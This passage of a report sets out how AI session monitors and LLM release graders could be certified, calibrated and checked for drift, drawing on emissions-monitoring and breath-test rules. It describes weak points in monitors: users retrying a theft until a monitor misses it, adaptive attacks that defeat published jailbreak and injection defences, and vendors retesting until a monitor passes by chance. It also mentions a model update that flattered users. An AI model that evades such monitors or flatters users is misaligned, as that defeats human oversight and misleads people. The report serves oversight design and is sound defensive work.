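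The cap on abstentions stops the vendor from meeting the error limits by passing every difficult log to an employee. With a million sessions a month, a 0.2% cap allows up to 2,000 such logs, or about 67 a day. The certifier also has to test whether the monitor abstains on the right cases. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that most AI agents cannot tell the tasks they will complete correctly from those they will fail. If session monitors have the same weakness, a monitor's confidence may be just as high when it wrongly gives a session a low misuse score.

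A monitor's approval needs an expiry date even if the monitor doesn't change, because methods of evasion do. The consultancy PUBLIC surveyed 11 accreditation schemes in five industries for the UK communications regulator. Its report, *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), found that holders often have to renew every year. PUBLIC later discussed a proposed four-year cycle for Ofcom's scheme in Ofcom's *Technology Notices Accreditation Feasibility Study* (2025), but warned that a tool's performance might decline over that time. Four years would be much too long for the session monitor.

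When the monitor's approval lapses, the company should lose permission to suspend sessions without review, but it should keep the monitor running. The monitor could hold suspicious actions while an employee decides. At the certificate's limits, this would add about 900 logs a month for employees to review, or 30 a day. If the release grader's approval lapsed, people would have to grade a sample of answers before any model shipped.

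### When a monitor is still the same instrument

An inspector can check the serial number and software version of a breath-alcohol device, but the session monitor's model may run on another company's servers, where the inspector can see little more than its name. Some names refer to whatever version the provider currently recommends. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name, found that the new version flattered users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

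A provider can also change a model's behaviour by accident. In a September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic described a fault that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The fault affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline users were reporting. Differences between providers are also common. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025) compared 31 hosted versions of Meta's Llama models with Meta's published weights, and 11 produced a detectably different range of answers.

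The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group of government bodies, warns evaluators about such differences in its July 2026 document *Best Practice*. For example, a provider may store a model's weights at lower precision to save money. The network recommends recording the provider and any known settings, then checking a few results against published scores. This check could reveal a badly degraded model, but a few test questions would not show that a monitor's false-positive rate had risen from 1 in 21,000 to 1 in 10,000.

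Provider safeguards can interfere with LLM judges that grade dangerous material. If the release grader's judge ran on a service that reroutes or blocks flagged requests, as Anthropic's does, the most harmful answers would be the most likely to reach a different judge or get no grade. The certificate should therefore state whether the provider's safeguards are on, and the grader should abstain whenever the provider reports switching the judge.

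Prompts are easier to keep unchanged because the company controls them, but small edits can matter. The Princeton researchers tested agents built on 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. The agents often coped well with technical faults such as timeouts, yet failed or acted differently when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. The researchers call these findings preliminary. They tested agents performing tasks, so a judge that only chooses between two labels may be less sensitive to wording.

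An unchanged model with an unchanged prompt can still give different outputs. The International Network notes that some variation remains even when a model's temperature, which controls the randomness in its word choice, is set to zero. One cause is that servers process requests in batches, and the batch size slightly alters the arithmetic. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. After they rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical, so a company that runs its own judge can remove this source of variation.

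LLM judges can vary in their scores as well as their wording. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that judges were often inconsistent when they scored the same text more than once. The Princeton team saw similar inconsistency in agents, which frequently succeeded on one attempt at a task and failed on the next under identical conditions. More accurate models were not always more consistent, so an upgrade that improves a monitor's average accuracy could make its verdicts less repeatable.

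Inconsistency affects the two invented cases differently. Suppose the release grader's judge changes its verdict on 2% of answers from one run to the next, equally often in each direction. Among 10,000 answers, 200 verdicts would change, but the total marked harmful would typically move by about 14. That change matters only when the total is close to the threshold. The company should decide before testing how many runs to average. Otherwise, staff could repeat the test until the model passes.

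If the session monitor misses thefts at random, a customer can keep trying the same theft until it works. If the monitor has a 90% chance of catching a certain theft each time, independently, a customer who tries it ten times has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. A monitor that always catches nine kinds of theft and always misses the tenth has the same average sensitivity, but repeating one of the nine would never work. The certifier should therefore run the monitor on each known violation several times and report how often the verdict changes.

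Repeated runs can also test whether a changed monitor still behaves like the old version. The company can replay 100,000 stored sessions through the old version twice and the new version once. If the old version's two runs disagree on 30 sessions, and the new version disagrees with the old one on 35, the change has hardly more effect than the monitor's ordinary variation. Someone still has to read the sessions where the verdicts differ. If most of them were new suspensions of harmless backup jobs, the monitor would fail, because its error limit is fewer than five wrong suspensions per 100,000 sessions.

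### Three rules for changes

The strictest rule is to require new approval for every change, as the FBI does for Rapid DNA booking systems. This is easy to enforce because any difference from the certificate ends the approval, but it discourages repairs. If customers discovered a phrase that fooled the session monitor, the company would have to either leave the gap open or lose its approval by fixing it.

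Re-testing according to the size of the change is more flexible, but someone has to judge the size. PUBLIC's feasibility study suggests tying an approval to one version and requiring a new assessment only after a significant update. The old version would stay approved until its normal expiry date. PUBLIC leaves open what would count as significant. The International Network recommends version numbers that distinguish major changes in an evaluation's design from minor adjustments and bug fixes, but developers assign these numbers based on what they meant to change. A one-word bug fix in a prompt could alter more verdicts than a new model, so the replay test is a better guide than the version number.

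The third rule is to approve planned changes in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through predetermined change control plans, which Congress authorised in December 2022. The FDA issued final guidance on these plans for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a plan that describes each intended modification, assesses its benefits and risks, and sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release it, including the test data and pass marks.

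If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. It cannot use the plan to release a version that fails the agreed tests, or to give the device a new intended use. The device must also be safe and effective without any of the planned changes.

The table shows how the rules might apply to the session monitor.

| Change | Approve every change | Re-test by size | Approve in advance |
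|---|---|---|---|
| Add a server to the malicious list | New approval | No test, or a short replay | Allowed if the plan covers list updates |
| Reword the prompt | New approval | Replay, then a full test if verdicts shift | Allowed if the new wording passes the planned tests |
| Move to the provider's next model | New approval | Full test | Allowed only if the plan covers model replacements and the new model passes |
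| Suspend Spanish sessions automatically | New approval | Full test in Spanish | New approval, because the certificate excludes it |

Approval in advance suits the session monitor best, because its vendor can predict most of the changes, though not their details. This approach relies on the vendor to run the tests honestly, since the certifier doesn't see each new version before release. The vendor must also control when changes take effect, so the company that hosts the underlying model would have to keep the old version available while the vendor tests the new one. If the company withdrew the old version early, the approval would have to lapse.

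The plan should also limit how often the vendor can retry a test. A monitor whose true false-positive rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing on 63,000 fresh sessions. If the vendor tested 20 such versions on separate samples, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be about 64%. The vendor should therefore report failed attempts as well as the successful one, and use new sessions each time.

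In an emergency, the certificate could let the vendor add rules that hold an action for an employee to review, but not rules that suspend sessions. The vendor could then respond to a new attack within hours, and the worst result for a harmless customer would be a delay. A new rule could trigger suspensions once it had passed the planned tests.

### Ofcom's accreditation of detection technology

Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, is setting up the public scheme closest to an approval for AI monitors. The Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom to require a platform or search service to use accredited technology against terrorism content or child sexual exploitation and abuse content. The technology must meet minimum accuracy standards that the government approves. Because the scheme assesses products, it is closer to what the ISO/IEC vocabulary calls certification than to accreditation.

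Ofcom published its advice and draft standards on 8 May 2026. The draft standards, in *Accreditation for terrorism/CSEA content detection technology* (2026), divide the assessment into four areas: technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability. Each area has several objectives, such as good datasets or consistent performance over time, and the developer answers questions about each one. Ofcom or an appointed assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, and 0 points for missing or misleading evidence.

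Scores are percentages of the maximum points. A product needs at least 80% on performance metrics, 40% on every other objective, 60% in each of the four areas, and 60% overall. If half the answers in an area earned 5 points and half earned 1, the area would score exactly 60%. A product could therefore be accredited with notable limitations in about half its evidence, as long as the limitations were spread so that each objective passed. The overall minimum has no effect, because any product with at least 60% in every area also has at least 60% overall.

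Ofcom's draft sets no maximum error rate. Developers must report the false-positive rate, show that the technology detects the target content, and show that they used the results to judge whether the technology was suitable. A thorough evaluation of a mediocre classifier might therefore earn more points than a thin evaluation of an excellent one. Ofcom wanted principles that fit both terrorism content, which often needs judgement about context, and known abuse images, which software can match against a database. A single error limit would have been hard to set for both, but Ofcom could have asked for a separate limit for each type of technology.

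The assessor also does not have to run the product. Ofcom considered independent performance testing, but MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026) reports that the regulator decided not to make it mandatory. Cost is one argument for that decision. PUBLIC estimated that setting up the scheme would cost £1.2 million to £9.3 million with independent testing, and £233,000 to £1.8 million without it. Testers would also need lawful access to illegal images and a secure place to keep them.

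Some respondents to Ofcom's consultation wanted developers to test their products on the same data. The National Crime Agency thought this could build trust, and Videntifier, a company that makes matching technology, proposed a standard test database. In an annex to its advice, Ofcom replied that it would have no straightforward way to know whether developers had run such tests honestly. This is a good objection to relying on those tests, but it applies equally to the results Ofcom has agreed to accept.

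Another company, Cyacomb, argued that Ofcom could accredit a general method, such as matching files against a database of known images, instead of every product that uses it. Ofcom insists on assessing individual products, because the standards are meant to show that a particular developer has taken steps to make its technology accurate. Cyacomb also asked which updates would end an accreditation. Ofcom has left that question until it puts the scheme into operation.

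The UK government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on 4 September. Ofcom can now build the accreditation scheme around them. PUBLIC expected that to take 6 to 14 months, and assessing a product to take another 4 to 9 months. The first accredited product may therefore not appear until the second half of 2027, unless much of the preparation is already complete.

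Accreditation alone will not permit anyone to rely on an individual output. Ofcom's draft states that accreditation does not mean a regulator has approved the technology or endorsed its use. Before requiring a service to use a product, Ofcom must separately decide that this is necessary and proportionate, and it may commission tests of whether the product suits that service. Ofcom could then require the service to use the technology to identify illegal content and to take that content down quickly.

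Some services already remove content without review. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* explains that platforms can automatically block files that match known illegal images, which also spares staff from viewing them. Ofcom plans to expand this kind of matching from early 2027, if Parliament agrees, and to make certain services look for previously unknown abuse images. The two tasks need separate decisions about review, because matching compares a file with one that somebody has already classified, whereas a classifier has to label a new image without that reference.

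### BSI's assessment and NIST's blind tests

The British Standards Institution (BSI) announced three AI schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. The relevant one, the AI Performance Assessment for Large Language Models, covers finished applications such as chatbots and summarisation tools. BSI can test whether an application's answers are correct, relevant, consistent with the facts and free of toxic language. It tests the application with the customer's own data, prompts and safeguards, which is much closer to testing the installed product than testing the underlying model would be.

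The customer receives an independent evaluation of the results, with strengths and areas for improvement. The customer can use the evaluation to help decide whether to deploy the application, or show it to buyers. As Biometric Update describes it, the scheme doesn't authorise unreviewed use or set an error limit above which an application fails. The session monitor is also a language-model application, but a BSI assessment would help the monitor's buyers only if it measured how often the monitor suspends harmless sessions and how often it misses violations.

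Another of the three schemes assesses how well a developer manages the risks of a particular AI product. Successful applicants get a certificate, a technical report and BSI's Mark of Trust. Because the assessment concerns the developer's risk management, the mark on a session monitor is not evidence that the monitor is accurate, though a buyer could easily mistake it for that.

NIST launched its own testing programme, AI Technology Evaluation, on 27 July 2026. Developers can volunteer models for testing on unseen data, and NIST supplies the infrastructure, scores the models and publishes the results. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists the first subjects as quantum dots, genomics and events in video. The programme is starting with models that interpret images. Outside researchers can also contribute datasets and have NIST test leading models on them, according to PYMNTS's *NIST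 Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

NIST plans to add language processing, which might allow text-based tasks for monitors. If NIST accepts such tasks, someone could contribute a hidden set of agent sessions that vendors could not tune a monitor to. But NIST warns users not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks, and it does not endorse products. Its scores can help a buyer choose which monitors to test further, but they are not approval to act on any of a monitor's verdicts.

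### What evaluators should report

A certifier could take some of the certificate's fields from guidance on reporting AI evaluations, such as NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. It is voluntary and meant for people who run such evaluations. NIST released an initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It was still a draft when the International Network's document cited it in July.

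According to the Princeton comment, NIST's draft advises evaluators to document their settings, quantify uncertainty and qualify their claims. The draft also suggests that they consider publishing results for individual test questions as well as totals, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. The Princeton researchers want the final version to make repeated runs a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to state whether a result supports a system that assists people or one that acts alone, because 90% accuracy may be enough for assisting people but too low for acting alone.

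The International Network gives a more detailed list of what evaluators should record: the model's version and provider, the exact version of the evaluation code, the prompts, the scoring rules and whether safeguards were on. Evaluators should also keep logs from both the judge and the tested model, check the judge against human judgements on a representative sample, and report any remark by the tested model that it is being evaluated. A company that kept these records for the release grader could fill in most of the certificate's technical fields and repeat the test later.

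But the network's document mainly covers tests of what a model can do. It excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way and attempts to get past a model's safeguards, including automated tests of whether the model refuses. The release grader does both. The document also leaves out how to interpret results, so an evaluator could follow all of its advice and still have no rule for deciding whether a 2.3% rate of harmful answers is low enough to ship. Neither document covers the session monitor, because it watches customers' sessions and does not run a benchmark. Someone would still have to write the monitor's error limits, abstention rule and expiry date.

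## Calibrating the system where it runs and detecting drift

The session monitor's certificate describes how one version performed in tests. Once a company connects that version to its own agents, the error rates may differ from those in the tests, and they can keep changing even if nobody edits the monitor. The company therefore has to calibrate the monitor, which means comparing its results with reference values and correcting for the difference. The company then has to keep checking for drift, a change in the error rates after validation.

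The rules for monitoring industrial emissions cover both on-site calibration and drift in detail. Instruments in the chimneys of incinerators and power stations measure pollutants continuously, and their readings take effect without anyone checking each one. English regulators use the readings to decide whether a plant has kept to its permit. In the United States, the readings determine how many emission allowances a power plant must give up. An instrument that drifts low saves its operator money, so regulators don't rely on the original approval alone.

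### The four checks in EN 14181

EN 14181 is the European standard for instruments permanently installed on a chimney. It sets three "quality assurance levels" (QALs) and an annual test. The Environment Agency's *Monitoring stack emissions* (2025), statutory guidance for England, explains how operators must apply them.

QAL1 certifies the type of instrument. The certificate states a range of concentrations, and a narrow range is better because the permitted errors are percentages of the range. An error of 4% is 3 milligrams per cubic metre (mg/m³) on a range up to 75 mg/m³, but 8 mg/m³ on a range up to 200 mg/m³. For an incinerator, the certified range should extend to no more than 1.5 times the daily emission limit. According to SEPA's *Applying BS EN 14181*, a guide from Scotland's environmental regulator, QAL1 shows only that the instrument is potentially suitable.

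QAL2 calibrates the instrument on the plant's own chimney, because factors such as the probe's position can bias an instrument that performed well elsewhere. An accredited laboratory measures the gas with a standard reference method at the same time as the instrument, at least 15 times over at least three days. The laboratory then fits a straight line that converts the instrument's signal into a corrected reading.

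An instrument passes only if its corrected readings do not scatter too widely around the laboratory's. *Revision to the Quality Assurance Standard of Automated Measuring Systems EN14181* (Graham, 2015) gives the example of a plant with a daily limit of 100 mg/m³ for nitrogen oxides and a permissible uncertainty of 20 mg/m³. EN 14181 treats this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, so dividing it by 1.96 gives a standard deviation of 10.2 mg/m³. Multiplying that by 0.976, the factor for 15 pairs of measurements, gives 10.0 mg/m³, the largest standard deviation allowed for the differences between instrument and laboratory. An instrument whose true scatter is exactly 10.2 mg/m³ passes about half the time.

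The calibration is valid only for concentrations similar to those the laboratory measured, normally up to 10% above the highest corrected reading. Each week the operator checks how many readings fall outside this range. One of the standard's rules requires a new calibration if more than 5% of readings fall outside it in more than five weeks between annual tests. The Environment Agency allows up to 10% of readings outside the range, because occasional spikes were triggering new calibrations that were no better than the old ones.

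QAL3 is the operator's own regular check. The operator gives the instrument a gas containing none of the pollutant and another with a known concentration, then plots the two readings on a control chart with a warning limit and an alarm limit. Graham reports that the alarm limit can be at most half the permissible uncertainty (10 mg/m³ in his example) and that the warning limit may be a quarter of it (5 mg/m³).

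Operators should not adjust the instrument while its readings stay within the limits. Temperature and pressure cause small variations that can look like drift, and correcting for them can make the readings less accurate. If an operator corrected a stable instrument by the full deviation after every reading, the variance of its errors would double.

The annual surveillance test is a smaller version of QAL2, with at least five pairs of measurements. With so few pairs, the standard allows 1.5 times as much scatter, or about 14 mg/m³ in Graham's example. The instrument's average difference from the laboratory must also not exceed 10.2 mg/m³ plus a margin for chance. If the scatter is 5 mg/m³, that margin is 4.8 mg/m³, so the instrument can read 15 mg/m³ too low on average and still pass.

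The annual test therefore fails an instrument only on fairly clear evidence that its calibration is wrong. Feng and colleagues' test instead puts the burden of proof on whoever claims that the model is safe. A buyer who hears that a monitor "passed its annual check" should ask which approach the tester used, especially if the sample was small.

An instrument that fails the annual test needs an investigation and a new QAL2. Operators must also repeat QAL2 every five years and after major repairs or changes of fuel that affect the calibration. The Environment Agency allows up to six months for repairs and re-testing after a failure. A session monitor would issue thousands of suspensions in that time.

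### Relative accuracy and missing data in the United States

The US rules are in Part 75 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which covers power plants in emissions trading programmes. A plant in the sulphur dioxide programme must hold an allowance for every ton it emits. Part 75 requires relative accuracy tests, in which testers compare the instrument with a reference method in at least nine runs:

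relative accuracy = (average difference + 95% confidence margin) / average reference reading

Relative accuracy ignores the sign of the average difference, and a lower result is better. Suppose the reference method averages 100 parts per million and the instrument averages 96, with a standard deviation of 3 in the differences. The confidence margin is 2.3. Adding it to the average difference of 4 and dividing by the reference average of 100 gives a relative accuracy of 6.3%. The usual limit for sulphur dioxide is 10%, and an instrument at 7.5% or lower normally needs the test once a year instead of twice.

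This instrument passes, but its shortfall of 4 is larger than the margin of 2.3, so it is probably not due to chance. The operator must then multiply later readings by 1 + 4/96, or about 1.04. If an instrument reads high, the operator can repair or replace it, but can't use the formula to lower the plant's reported emissions.

Part 75 also specifies what the operator reports when the instrument isn't working. For sulphur dioxide, eCFR's *Standard missing data procedures for SO2, NOX, and flow rate* sets values that depend on the length of the gap and on how often the instrument has been producing valid data:

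| Hours with valid data | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | The same average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | The same average or the 95th percentile, whichever is higher |
| 80% to 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | Same |
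| Below 80% | Highest concentration the plant could potentially emit | Same |

Another section of the eCFR requires the operator to recalculate the share of valid hours throughout the gap, so a long outage can move the plant into a worse row of the table. A plant that normally emits 200 parts per million but could emit 1,500 would eventually have to report 1,500 for every missing hour, which would cost more than repairing the instrument.

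An AI evaluator needs a similar rule because its missing grades may not be random. Suppose the release grader's judge receives 10,000 answers, marks 400 as harmful and returns no grade for another 100. The raw harmful rate is 4.04% if the company drops the missing grades and 5% if it counts them as harmful. Counting them as harmful is safer because a provider's safeguards are most likely to block the worst answers. It also gives the developer a reason to fix the fault.

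Penalties for missing data make a poor reading more attractive than no reading. A vendor penalized for every abstention may lower the monitor's standard for giving a verdict. The company therefore has to test the monitor's accuracy as well as count missing verdicts, as Part 75 does with emissions data.

### Calibrating on the company's own sessions

The steps for emissions instruments translate fairly directly to the session monitor:

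| Emissions monitoring | Session monitor |
|---|---|
| Certify the type of instrument (QAL1) | Certify one version of the monitor for stated inputs |
| Compare it with a reference method on the chimney (QAL2) | Run it on the company's sessions without automatic suspensions, and compare its verdicts with experts' labels |
| Watch for readings outside the calibrated range | Count sessions unlike those in the calibration sample |
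| Check it with known gases (QAL3) | Re-check suspensions each week and insert known violations |
| Have an accredited laboratory repeat a smaller test each year | Have an outside tester repeat part of the calibration each year |
| Report unfavourable values for missing data | Hold risky actions in sessions the monitor could not read |

Testing the monitor takes far more measurements than the 15 pairs used for an emissions instrument. Each emissions pair shows how far the instrument is from the reference, so 15 pairs reveal a lot about its accuracy. A verdict on a session is only right or wrong, and the monitor is supposed to suspend fewer than 1 in 21,000 harmless sessions, so even the smallest test needs 63,000 sessions. At a million sessions a month, the company would collect that many in about two days. But two days could miss weekend work and month-end accounting jobs, so a trial of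 at least a month would be better. Employees should handle the flags during the trial.

During calibration, test sessions should follow the same path as real ones. The Environment Agency requires laboratories to check the signal from the analyser to the plant's data logger. For the session monitor, this means starting real agents on test accounts instead of pasting finished logs into the monitor. Pasted logs would not show whether the company's software truncates long logs before the monitor reads them.

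The method used to check a monitor has to be more accurate than the monitor. If reviewers reading the logs misjudge 3% of correct suspensions and 3% of wrong ones, a monitor that is wrong in 5% of suspensions will appear to be wrong in about 7.7%. The company should measure how often reviewers disagree before it attributes errors to the monitor.

Correcting the monitor usually means moving its threshold. The certificate fixes the threshold at a misuse score of 90, so the company cannot change it locally unless the approved change plan allows a range, such as 88 to 94. The company should test the new threshold on fresh sessions, as in the original validation.

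The company also needs to define the range of sessions for which its calibration is valid. If 2% of sessions involved database administration during calibration and 15% do a year later, the old error rates may no longer apply, even if nobody has found a mistake. A weekly count of sessions by length, language, tools and type of work would reveal this shift before there were enough errors to show that the rates had changed. It would not reveal a violation disguised as ordinary work.

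### Detecting wrong suspensions

Suppose the company has tuned the monitor so that 5% of its suspensions are wrong. The monitor suspends about 220 sessions a week, and reviewers re-check 200 of them afterwards. They should find about ten mistakes, but the number will vary by chance. The standard error of the weekly percentage is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 200) = 1.54 percentage points

A common control limit is three standard errors above the expected value, which here is 9.6%. Nineteen wrong suspensions would be 9.5%, just below the limit, so 20 or more count as a signal of drift. If nothing has changed, that many will occur in about 0.27% of weeks, or about once every seven years. False alarms are therefore rare enough for the company to act on every signal.

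The limit is slower to detect moderate drift. If the share of wrong suspensions doubles to 10%, a weekly check has about a 53% chance of signalling. If it rises to 8%, the chance is only about 18%. Combining four weeks of results lowers the limit to about 7.3%, or 59 mistakes in 800 suspensions. At a true rate of 8%, the combined check signals about three-quarters of the time, while the chance that at least one of four separate weekly checks signals is slightly over half. EN 14181 permits cumulative sum (CUSUM) charts, which add up small deviations over time, for the same reason.

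A signal can occur even when the monitor has not changed. At the certificate's limits, the monitor makes about 900 correct suspensions and 47 wrong ones a month. If customers commit half as many violations, correct suspensions fall to 450 while wrong ones stay at 47, so the share that is wrong rises from 5% to 9.5%. The company should also chart wrong suspensions per 100,000 sessions. If that number is steady, the monitor's false-positive rate probably is too. Any given suspension is still more likely to be wrong than before, so the company may need to raise the threshold anyway.

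### Detecting misses with inserted cases

Re-checking suspensions does not measure how many violations the monitor misses. The monitor misses about 100 violations a month among roughly 999,000 unflagged sessions. If reviewers read 200 of those sessions at random, the chance that they find no violation is (1 − 100/999,000)^200, or 98%. If the monitor began missing 300 violations a month, that chance would still be 94%.

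The company therefore has to insert violations it already knows about. Airports do something similar with threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags to test the screeners. For the session monitor, staff could use test accounts to run agents that copy fake passwords to a server the company controls. These sessions should look like customers' sessions to the monitor, and staff should leave them out of the statistics on real suspensions.

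If 200 violations are inserted each week and the monitor's expected sensitivity is 90%, it should miss about 20. The limit for the miss rate, set three standard errors above the expected 10%, is 16.4%, so 33 or more misses in a week signal drift. If sensitivity falls to 80%, the weekly check will exceed this limit about nine times out of ten.

Emissions laboratories face a similar problem at very clean plants. Measurements that are all close to zero can't show how the instrument responds to high concentrations, and the Environment Agency doesn't allow anyone to increase emissions deliberately for the test. EN 14181 lets laboratories add readings of a test gas near the emission limit to help fit the calibration line. But laboratories can't use those readings in the test of scatter, because clean gas from a cylinder is easier to measure than gas in a chimney.

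The Environment Agency warns that no artificial material accurately imitates a known concentration of dust. Operators can still use an optical filter to check that the instrument responds as it did last month. Inserted sessions are more like the filter than the test gas, because they can show that the monitor still catches what it used to catch, but not what share of real thefts it catches.

Employees tend to write short, recognisable attacks, while a customer might hide a theft in legitimate security work. A fixed collection contains only methods that someone has already thought of, whereas customers can adapt to the monitor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and malicious instructions hidden in data. In the original evaluations, attacks almost never succeeded against most of these defences, but attacks designed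 for each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The company should pay testers to devise new attacks on the current monitor, and report those results separately from the weekly trend.

A set made only of violations can also mislead. The first version of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) reported that GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether 500 numbers were prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4% between two versions three months apart. All 500 numbers were prime, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that the older version nearly always answered "prime" and the newer one "not prime". When Chen, Zaharia and Zou added composite numbers, accuracy fell from 84% to 51%. The company should therefore also insert harmless sessions that resemble the violations.

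The company has to replace old cases as vendors learn them, but a new set may be harder, which could look like drift. The Environment Agency advises operators changing gas cylinders to take at least five readings from the old cylinder and five from the new one, then reset the baseline, so that nobody mistakes a difference between cylinders for drift. The company can similarly run the old and new cases side by side for a few weeks.

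### Evidence from deployed AI systems

There is little public evidence on how the error rates of AI monitors change in service. Most of what developers have disclosed concerns the underlying models. In 2025, a fault sent some Claude requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the resulting decline in quality, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations users complained about. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A company that tests its session monitor only on a separate copy could miss the same kind of fault.

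NIST's guidance is less specific than the emissions rules. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) advises organisations to monitor how an AI system behaves in production and to plan for appeals, overrides, incident response and decommissioning. It does not set a test interval or an error limit, so a company following it would still have to choose every number in its weekly checks. NIST's *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026) covers unsolved problems in this area and is not a standard like EN 14181.

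### What follows a signal

The company should decide in advance what happens after a signal, because staff under pressure can easily find reasons to delay. When the chart of wrong suspensions signals, the monitor should immediately lose permission to suspend sessions. It can instead hold risky actions for an employee to review, as it would if its approval had lapsed.

The same response would be wrong when the monitor starts missing inserted violations. Its suspensions may still be right, and stopping them would let more misuse continue. Its decisions to leave sessions alone are the unreliable ones. The company can't review 230,000 sessions a week, but it can start holding actions at a lower misuse score, such as 50 instead of 70, and require approval for the most dangerous actions whatever the score.

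To find the cause, staff should then check whether the vendor changed the model, the logs arrived incomplete, the customers' work changed, or reviewers began applying a different standard. Automatic suspensions should resume only after the repaired monitor passes a fresh test. Passing one weekly check is not enough, because a monitor that is wrong in 10% of suspensions passes it almost half the time.

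For the same reason, the company can't assume that the fault began after the last week without a signal. If 10% of suspensions had already been wrong, the chance of passing four weekly checks in a row would be about 5%. The company should therefore treat a run of four passed weeks as the last good check, and re-examine suspensions from those weeks as well as the week of the signal. Reviewers have already read 1,000 of these roughly 1,100 suspensions, so about 100 remain.

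Finding past misses takes more work. The company can run the repaired monitor on stored logs from the affected period and have employees read the sessions where the verdict changed. If sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 80%, this should find up to about 100 missed violations for each month the fault lasted. For the release grader, the company would regrade every model that passed after the last good check and have people read a sample of answers from any model still in use.

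### New Jersey's missing thermometer check

The Supreme Court of New Jersey accepted the Alcotest 7110 breath-alcohol device as reliable in 2008, on condition that the state recalibrate each device twice a year. In 2016, the state charged a police coordinator with skipping a step in that procedure and falsely certifying that he had followed it. The court's *State v. Eileen Cassidy* (2018) describes the consequences.

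Coordinators calibrate the device with vapour from alcohol solutions heated to 34°C, roughly the temperature of human breath. They must confirm the temperature to within 0.2 degrees, using a thermometer traceable to NIST's standards. An expert testified that an undetected error of one degree would change the device's readings by 7%. A 7% increase would turn a true blood alcohol level of 0.076% into a reading above the legal limit of 0.08%.

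The court rejected the state's argument that the thermometer was redundant because two other probes also measured the temperature. The device's manufacturer had made and calibrated both probes, so a mistake in its laboratory could affect both, and nobody knew how uncertain their measurements were. The scientist who designed the procedure had included the thermometer as a check independent of the manufacturer. A company similarly lacks an independent check if it lets its monitor's vendor supply the test cases, label them and report the results.

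The coordinator's devices had tested 20,667 people. More than 13,000 of their cases ended in findings of guilt, according to an order by the Supreme Court of New Jersey (2019). The court never determined how many readings were wrong. It ruled that results from devices calibrated without the thermometer were inadmissible and ordered the state to notify everyone affected. It also relaxed a five-year deadline for challenging convictions, because the state had taken about a year to tell people about the problem.

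The look-back was faulty. Thomas Zingis faced a heavier sentence for drunk driving in 2018 because of a 2012 conviction. Prosecutors argued that the earlier case was unaffected because it came from another county and he had received no notice, and two courts agreed. The Supreme Court of New Jersey's *State v. Thomas Zingis* (2024) reports that a retired judge later investigated and found that the state had not identified or notified everyone affected. The court ordered the state to publish the coordinator's calibration records and a redacted spreadsheet of 236,664 breath tests so that people could match a test to a device. If the state had reliably linked tests to calibrations from the start, it could have listed the affected people in 2016.

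### Massachusetts's breath-test office

The failure in Massachusetts was broader. The state police's Office of Alcohol Testing introduced the Alcotest 9510 in 2011 but had no written protocol for calibrating it until September 2014, according to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Hallinan* (2023). Until then, its scientists worked from various checklists. If a device failed its first certification attempt, they set it aside and tried again later, and sent it for repair only if it failed twice. A device that passes on the second attempt may be sound, but its first failure is still evidence about its reliability. The same applies to a monitor's failed tests when its vendor keeps retrying them.

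In 2017, a judge hearing about 600 consolidated cases excluded breath test results from before the office had formal procedures but rejected more fundamental challenges to the device, as *Decision casts doubt on 'thousands' of OUI cases* (2017) reported. Misconduct in how the office disclosed evidence to defendants then came to light, according to the state's legal update *Admissiblity of Breath Test Results*. In *Hallinan*, the Supreme Judicial Court found that the misconduct had violated the rights of about 27,000 defendants. It excluded breath tests they took between 1 June 2011 and 18 April 2019 from any later trial.

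Those defendants no longer have to prove government misconduct in their own cases, but the court did not cancel their convictions. The Boston Bar Association's *Breath Test Litigation Update* explains that someone who pleaded guilty must still show a reasonable probability that they would not have done so had they known of the misconduct. The defendant in *Commonwealth v. Amber Ivy* (Massachusetts Appeals Court, 2024) failed to show this and lost.

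## Setting standards and accrediting those who test and certify

The Massachusetts breath-test office worked for about three years without a written calibration protocol. Accreditation provides for visits by outside assessors, who would have discovered this the first time they asked to see the protocol. It applies to laboratories, inspectors and certifiers, so for AI it covers the people who test the session monitor or release grader, and only indirectly the software itself.

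### From a standard to a certificate

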